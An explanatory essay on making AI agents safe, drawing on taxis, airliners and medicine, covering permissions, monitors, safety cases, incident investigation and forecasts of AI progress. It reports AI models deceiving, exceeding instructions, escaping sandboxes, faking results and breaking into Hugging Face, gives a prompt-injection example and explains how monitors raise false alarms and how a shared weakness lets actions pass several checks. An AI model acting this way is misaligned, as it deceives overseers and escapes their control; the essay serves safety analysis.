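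Waymo has recalled its software several times. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted which way the pickup would move. Every Waymo car had the same software, so any of them could make the same mistake, but Waymo could also correct it in all of them with one update.

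Another recall, in December 2025, covered about 3,000 cars after some had driven past stopped school buses. None of these incidents injured anyone, so the problem could not have shown up in the injury statistics.

### Airliners

Aviation regulators require that any failure capable of destroying an airliner be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean no more than once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing can't realistically confirm such a rate for flight software. Yet flying is very safe, with seven fatal airline accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024.

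Downer, who wrote about the Aloha accident, credits this record to manufacturers keeping designs in service for decades and changing them a little at a time. Each accident exposes a false belief that engineers can then correct. An old aircraft's record is good evidence about a new one because the two are so similar. Pilot training and air traffic control must have contributed too.

A system's safety record may not hold after a new part is added. Earlier Boeing 737s had flown safely for decades, but for the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down because of a reading from a single sensor. Two almost new MAX planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died.

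### Do AI agents meet the same conditions?

These technologies became safe enough under conditions that made it possible to learn from their failures:

| Condition | Medicines, mammograms, taxis and airliners | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|
| The product is stable | A pill stays the same for decades, and airliners change slowly. Waymo's software changes more often | Companies replace models every few months |
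| The task is limited | Treat an illness, score an X-ray, drive on mapped roads, fly between airports | Almost anything a customer asks for |
| Failures come to light quickly | Crashes do, but side effects and missed cancers can take years | A broken program does, but a faked record may not |
| Society can bear a single failure | Yes, though it may be terrible for the people involved | Depends on what the agent can control |

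Feedback can be slow, as long as it arrives before the product changes too much. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two sister models later that month, and it planned another version for October. By the time a five-year trial of an agent ended, hardly anyone would still be using the model it had tested. Waymo copes with changing software because its taxis gather evidence quickly. The total distance they had driven rose from about 220 million miles in March 2026 to 270 million in June.

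Customers can choose to meet some of these conditions. If a firm lets an agent only book meeting rooms, the task is limited, the failures are minor and obvious, and the firm can count them much as Waymo counts crashes. The same model with access to the firm's bank account, email and servers meets almost none of the conditions. Most of the precautions below are meant to restore one of them, and each can fail in a different way.

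### Limited permissions

An agent can't misuse a power it doesn't have. The bank that rejects refunds above £50 could still lose £500,000 if an agent issued 10,000 refunds of £50 in a day. If the payment software also caps total refunds at £5,000 a day, the bank can't lose more than that on refunds in a day, whatever the model does.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive access to tools among the causes of accidents. It mentions an agent that had remote access to its user's computer, made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. An agent that could only read files could not have done this.

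Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records and send emails can leak the records. Limits also depend on the software that enforces them, and in July OpenAI's agents found flaws in the software that enforced theirs. Many useful jobs also require dangerous permissions. For example, an agent can't repair a live database without being able to change it.

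### Proofs about the surrounding system

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world that the AI system acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will stay within the specification if the world model is right. Nobody can yet verify a whole chatbot, but the proof can cover just a simple device that stands between the neural network and the world.

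Suppose a neural network recommends doses for an insulin pump, and doctors want the pump never to deliver more than 2 units in any hour. If the network asks for *r* units and the pump has already delivered *d* units in the past hour, a short program can deliver

min(*r*, 2 − *d*)

If the pump has delivered 1.5 units in the past hour and the network outputs a dose of 3, the patient gets 0.5. No dose can bring the total for the past hour above 2 units. This applies to the last dose in any one-hour period, and all the earlier doses in that period count towards *d*, so the period's total can't exceed 2 units. This holds even if the network outputs a dose of 1,000 units, and an engineer can check it by reading a line of code instead of billions of parameters.

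The proof doesn't show that 2 units is safe. That dose may be too much for a small child, or for someone who has skipped dinner. Too little insulin is dangerous too, and the rule allows a dose of zero. These are faults in the world model and the specification, which people have to write and can get wrong. The approach is most promising where the harm is a measurable quantity, such as a dose, a speed or a sum of money. It is hard to see how anyone could specify every harmful email.

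### Actions that people can undo

If people can reverse an agent's actions, a mistake does damage only until someone notices it. If an agent deletes a folder at noon and the firm has a backup from 11 a.m., the firm loses an hour's work. A shop can get a similar benefit by holding an agent's orders for a day before paying.

Backups help only if someone finds the mistake in time. If a firm keeps backups for 30 days and then discovers that its agent has been corrupting invoices for 45 days, every remaining copy may contain errors. The agent must also have no way to alter or delete the backups. Some actions can't be undone even with backups, such as emailing private medical records to a stranger.

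### A release that testing stopped

A company can also decide not to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

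The fault was closely related to what would have made the model attractive. Gangwar writes that people had expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying when blocked will finish more tasks, but it is also more likely to bypass a block that someone put there on purpose.

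OpenAI made this decision by testing the model, seeing how it tended to behave and comparing that with a standard. It didn't need a theory of the model's mechanisms. This is evidence that people can learn something useful about a black box before an accident.

A good record is much weaker evidence about the next version of an AI model than about the next version of an airliner. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra the company's most aligned model to date. OpenAI had tested its models with traps built from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the set of cybersecurity tasks behind the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet within four weeks of publication, OpenAI had rejected GPT-6 Astra's successor.

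Nobody can know how many accidents the decision prevented, if any. Testing before release also comes too late to prevent some accidents, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Another company might have released a similar model, and OpenAI has a reason to relax its standard if a rival gets ahead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but customers have little way to know.

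### Release in stages

A company can release a model to a few customers before releasing it widely. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to do this with GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with customers approved one at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). OpenAI later planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first.

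Suppose an agent causes a serious accident once in 10,000 tasks. If 1,000 customers give it 20 tasks each, the company can expect about two accidents and has an 86% chance of at least one. If it releases the agent to a million such customers at once, it can expect about 2,000 accidents, possibly before it has understood the first. Releasing the agent in stages therefore limits how many accidents happen before the company can react. Because it doesn't limit the severity of each accident, it is a poor precaution against a failure that must never happen.

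The first customers' experience may also differ from that of later customers. Security professionals who volunteer to test an agent will probably supervise it better than a busy shopkeeper will. Some harms take longer to appear than any trial lasts, as with Vioxx. Others appear only when many agents work together, like the cheating that spread through Vaid's networks.

### Monitors and false alarms

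Once a model is in use, other software or people can check its actions before they take effect. OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra with monitors that read its reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in other companies' software built on the model, the task stops.

Monitoring costs money and can delay work. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also warns that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially during long agent runs.

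Because dangerous actions are rare, even a monitor that seldom flags harmless actions can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million actions are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 112 will be real. Staff who investigated 100 alarms would have a 41% chance of finding no dangerous actions. They could easily start to expect the next alarm to be false too, which may be part of why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the alert in June.

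An automatic pause doesn't depend on a person staying alert, but a company that finds the pauses annoying may raise the threshold until the monitor rarely interrupts anyone. The monitor will then miss more of the dangerous actions.

### Why three checks may be little better than one

Companies use several checks because each one misses something that another may catch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further safeguards for customers.

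Suppose a firm has three checks on its agent: a filter that blocks dangerous commands, an AI monitor and a human reviewer. Each misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. But suppose that 5% of dangerous actions defeat all three checks for the same reason, such as a misleading description that the agent attached to its command. Then at least one in 20 gets through, about fifty times as many as the firm expected.

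The firm wouldn't notice this by testing each check separately, because each would still miss one in ten dangerous actions. If a share *c* of dangerous actions defeats every check, each check misses a fraction *q* = (0.1 − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the remaining dangerous actions. If those misses are independent, the share of all dangerous actions that gets past all three checks is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³.

| Share that defeats every check | Share that gets through |
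|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1.1%, or about 1 in 93 |
| 5% | 5.0%, or about 1 in 20 |

If 5% of dangerous actions get past all three checks because of a shared weakness, adding a fourth check with the same weakness makes almost no difference. Replacing one of the three with a check that fails for different reasons could help a great deal.

Independence is rare even when people try to achieve it. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test cases, two or more versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard.

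AI monitors may have more in common than those students did. A company may build the monitor from the same model as the agent, or from one with similar training data, and both may then overlook the same danger. If three monitors read the agent's written reasoning, they will all miss a plan that the reasoning leaves out. A spending limit or a backup works without judging what the agent wrote, so it fails for other reasons.

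Firms can measure the overlap by testing their checks together on dangerous actions. If 5% of these actions get past every check, a test of about 100 would almost certainly reveal it. But by the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 actions without a miss to show that the share is below one in 1,000.

### Safety cases

Someone has to judge whether these imperfect precautions are enough together. In several industries, the company responsible has to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that governments encourage AI companies to write and share them.

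A safety case for a coding agent might claim that it will never permanently destroy a customer's data, and support this with three narrower claims:

1. The agent can change only copies of the data. The evidence is the permission settings and a failed attempt by security experts to get around them.
2. If it reaches the originals anyway, the company can restore them within an hour. The evidence is a monthly drill.
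3. The agent can't reach the backups. The evidence is that they are on a separate network with separate passwords.

A safety case sets out what the protection depends on, though it adds no protection of its own. A critic might ask whether the experts were as persistent as the agent. A safety case also makes clear when work should stop. If OpenAI's tests had relied on a written claim that agents could not get online, the staff who saw agents online in May would have known that the claim had failed.

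In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewards) continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

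Long experience with a system doesn't guarantee a good safety case either. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. An AI company that has already announced a release date could easily treat its own safety case the same way.

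Even a sound argument has to show that the system meets a level of safety people accept. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, think setting that level is the hardest step for general-purpose AI, because it needs moral as well as technical judgement. Engineers in a mature industry may be able to look up an approved threshold, such as aviation's one in a billion, but AI developers have no equivalent. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that the company should not make the moral judgement alone, and that it should depend on what society as a whole finds acceptable.

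### Investigating accidents

Airliners became safer partly because investigators found out why crashes happened and manufacturers acted on the findings. AI companies could also learn from their accidents and near misses. METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had already documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

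A good investigation looks for several causes. Ezell and colleagues divide them into features of the system, the conditions it was working in, and errors in the agent's reasoning. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the site the user's private files, and an agent reads the page and follows the instruction. The developer's filter was too weak, the page was malicious, and the agent mistook the page's text for a request from its user. Each cause suggests a different remedy. The developer can improve the filter or retrain the model, and the user's employer can block the site.

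Outsiders often lack the evidence to do this. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on public information, which seldom includes an agent's written reasoning or a record of the tools it used. They want developers to keep these records and give them to investigators on request. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, write that in September OpenAI introduced a new process for its staff to report safety problems. That should help the company learn, but outsiders still depend on what it chooses to publish.

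An opaque model can also leave investigators less certain about the cause of an accident than they usually are when they find a cracked bolt. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users too much. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but, when combined, "may have played a part in tipping the scales".

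AI investigators have one great advantage over air crash investigators because they can run the model again. METR wants them to be able to put it back in similar situations, change one detail at a time and see whether it still misbehaves. They could also search the training data for rewards that encouraged the behaviour, or train a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then the company may have replaced the model, but the findings will still be useful if it trains the new one in the same way.

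## How fast has AI progressed, and how well have forecasts held up?

Companies replace their AI models every few months, largely because each new one can do noticeably more than the last. The second step in the argument about accidents is that, because AI has progressed so fast, large unintended effects are a reasonable worry for the coming decades. To judge this claim, we need to know how people measure progress and how well they have predicted it.

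### How long a task can a model do?

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Pay skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task, and average their successful times.
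2. Have an AI agent attempt each task six times.
3. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

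A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a professional does in 27 hours. METR's human testers were new to each project, so they took longer than someone who already knew it. A task's difficulty also depends on more than its length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

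METR's original tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects that all of them had precise instructions and answers that a computer could check, unlike much of the work people care about. Kinniment and colleagues tried some tasks that call for judgement. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

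The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour estimate could mean anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

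Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Other ways to measure progress

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, so that AI models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. From September 2024, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174.

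An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, and the index covers only what its benchmarks test. The shape of a trend also depends heavily on the unit. For much of the same period, the best ECI score rose in a nearly straight line while the time horizon grew exponentially.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. It uses real projects that freelancers were paid to do in fields such as design, architecture and video. People judge whether an AI agent's version is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects at first, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 about a year later. The index leaves out projects that involve talking with a client or working in a team.

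Progress also makes old abilities cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on one PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at Epoch's estimated rate, so a single test can be a poor guide to the average. Falling costs let people run many more agents for the same money, though they don't show that models can do anything new.

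### Why a reliable model has a much shorter horizon

An agent that fails half the time is of little use for many jobs. METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. These two figures imply that β is about 0.6, and we can use this to work out the horizon at other success rates:

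| Success rate | Length of task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 18 minutes | Same curve, extended |
| 98% | 1 minute | Same curve, extended |

The last two rows are only illustrations. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects these horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. But METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, and for those tasks the 50% horizon is very misleading.

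Horizons seem to be even shorter in real work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They also failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If longer tasks are harder, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research is probably a few hours at most.

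*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on figures from inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark estimates for the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models of early September, Naam puts the benchmark estimate at 26.7 hours and OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes, or 1/133 of the estimate.

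Naam's comparison may exaggerate the gap. Researchers sometimes give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, as OpenAI probably did in ExploitGym. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach an 80% success rate. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long a job people can safely hand over to an agent.

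### What happens if the trend continues?

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. A horizon that doubles every seven months therefore grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 10. At the faster rate, a 27-hour horizon would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

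That forecast may be wrong, but its meaning is clear. Longer forecasts soon stop making sense. The table starts at 27 hours and is based on a working year of 2,000 hours.

| After | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 89 hours | 270 hours |
| 5 years | 5 working years | 1,400 working years |
| 10 years | 2,000 working years | 150 million working years |
| 20 years | 280 million working years | Over 100 million times the age of the universe |

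Nobody could measure how long a person takes to do a 150-million-year task. METR also counts only tasks that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so 1,000 separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task. The gap between the two columns also grows so fast that a small error in the doubling time makes a long forecast badly wrong.

It is also unclear how long a horizon would have to be to matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used METR's data to predict when AI could replace all of a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this method serviceable but admit they don't know what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

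### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson tried to extrapolate from past progress by asking a few AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. A typical answer was 5–10%. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and AI would have covered only another 4–7% of it by 2026. That is hard to reconcile with agents that complete software tasks longer than a working day. The experts may have judged past progress well but misjudged the distance left, or the pace may have changed.

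Large surveys have asked for dates instead. Grace and colleagues asked published AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also asked when machines could do this for every occupation.

| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
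| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years closer in the year between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT came out. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates in the last two columns should be close together, but they are decades apart. The surveys are therefore better evidence that progress surprised experts than of when AI will reach any of these milestones.

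The Forecasting Research Institute has checked AI predictions from its 2022 tournament against results. The participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. By 2025, AI had done better on four tests than most of them expected. The superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One result was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

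Forecasters who extend trends have also underestimated the pace of progress. Using data up to April 2026, one group predicted that models answering without written reasoning could have a time horizon above 7 minutes by 2028 and of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

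### Forecasts that were too fast

People have overestimated AI for just as long. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought it obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, and said that people should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, radiologists still read every mammogram in Sweden's successful screening trial.

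Some recent forecasts also predicted progress too early. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later revised that figure to about 75%.

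Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, the 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, reads like a "basically reasonable history" of the next four years. However, the blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, and people tend to remember the forecasters who were right.

The same forecaster can overestimate AI progress and later underestimate it. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below what METR later estimated for Anthropic.

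Judgments of a forecast's accuracy can change within months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the guess was much too conservative. But METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is very close to it. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

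These misses suggest that forecasts a year or two ahead can be informative if the error bars are wide, but the record gives little reason to trust a forecast of a particular date 20 years away.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could speed up if AI does more of the research that produces better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

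The most important evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This roughly matches 2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

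Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that the published data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

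Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to train models with rewards. Progress may not have accelerated as much in work that is harder to check.

The AI Futures Project treated METR's estimate as a large surprise. As recently as August, its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to so large an effect by November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", AI that can replace all of a company's programmers, so the group's dates have shifted several times:

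| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI most likely in 2027, with later medians |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of AI that can replace the best human researchers before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect such AI in 2027 |

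The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Revising the forecast publicly deserves credit, but after changing this much within months, it could easily change again.

Faster progress today doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. If the first doubling of ability took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, five doublings would take just under two years. If each later one instead took 25% longer than the one before, because good ideas were harder to find or there weren't enough computers for experiments, five doublings would take more than eight years.

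Davidson thinks a doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back, but doesn't rule out a shortage later. METR saw no clear bottleneck, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

### What could slow it down?

Computing power has driven much of the progress, and companies can't increase it at the same rate forever. In a 2024 study for Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If a training run costs $1 billion today, the same growth would bring the cost to about $6 trillion in ten years and to more than the annual output of the United States in twelve. Training costs can't keep growing this fast, though better chips and methods could keep progress going for less money.

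Electricity is another limit. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much as 800,000 American homes, and new power stations and transmission lines often take years to build. Developers may also run short of training text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Developers can partly replace it with problems that computers can generate and check, but this works better for mathematics than for medical judgement.

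Some of the recent speed may come from companies rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, and the room for further increases is running out. A company can raise that share from 1% to 10% without buying more chips, but once the share is 50% it can at most double. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR found a doubling time of 3.6 months in November, up from 89 days (about 2.9 months) in January, but the tasks had changed, so this may not be a real slowdown.

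People could also choose to slow down AI development. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. OpenAI writes that its reasons for building an automated researcher don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement. A forecaster who extends a trend in computing power has no good way to predict political decisions like these.

### How long is "decades"?

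The claim that AI's progress makes large unintended effects a reasonable worry for the coming decades doesn't depend on the fastest forecasts. Suppose the time horizon doubles only every two years from now on, more slowly than at any time since METR's data begin in 2019. It would still grow from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work in ten years, and to 14 years of work in twenty. The 2023 survey's date for AI that can do every task, 2047, is also only 21 years away.

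If the AI Futures Project is right, "decades" seems far too long. Much of the change would come within two years, before a five-year trial like the one in Sweden could report its results. If its forecast is a decade too early, the systems people worry about would still arrive well within the period the claim covers.

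## Do more capable systems cause more or larger accidents?

Fast progress is a reason to expect more accidents only if more capable AI does more harm. It might do less, since a better model makes fewer mistakes. The total depends on three quantities:

harm per year = uses per year × failures per use × damage per failure

A better model usually fails less often at a given task. But because it is more useful, people use it more, and they give it work in which a failure costs more. Suppose a company replaces its agent with a better one:

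| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 100 million |
| Serious failures per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious failures per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average damage per failure | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| Total damage per year | £100,000 | £10 million |

Failures per task fall tenfold, but the number of tasks rises a hundredfold, so there are ten times as many failures. The average failure also does ten times as much damage, because customers now trust the agent with more valuable work, so total damage rises a hundredfold. Customers may be right to trust it with that work, since the expected loss per task is 10p with either agent.

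The number of AI accidents can rise while the total number of accidents falls. Waymo's taxis have more crashes in total as they drive further, but Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had far more over the same distance. An agent offers a similar benefit only if it replaces people who would have made more mistakes. If it does work that nobody did before, all its accidents are additional.

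### What incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of real-world harms and near harms from AI. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Until 2022, the annual total had stayed below 100.

The count has kept rising. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026, and a later roundup by Atherton (2026) reports 148 for May to July. The database numbers its entries in order, so we can work out the rest:

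| Period | Entries added |
|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | About 210 |

The count for each period includes incidents that happened earlier. Atherton explains that editors also work through older reports and add them in batches, as they did with a group of cases from Kosovo in the summer. One entry from November concerns a Taiwanese romance scam that began in 2022.

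The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects cases automatically from news in many languages. Its monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026. By 10 November, it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. That increase of nearly 700 a month isn't comparable with the January peak because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet.

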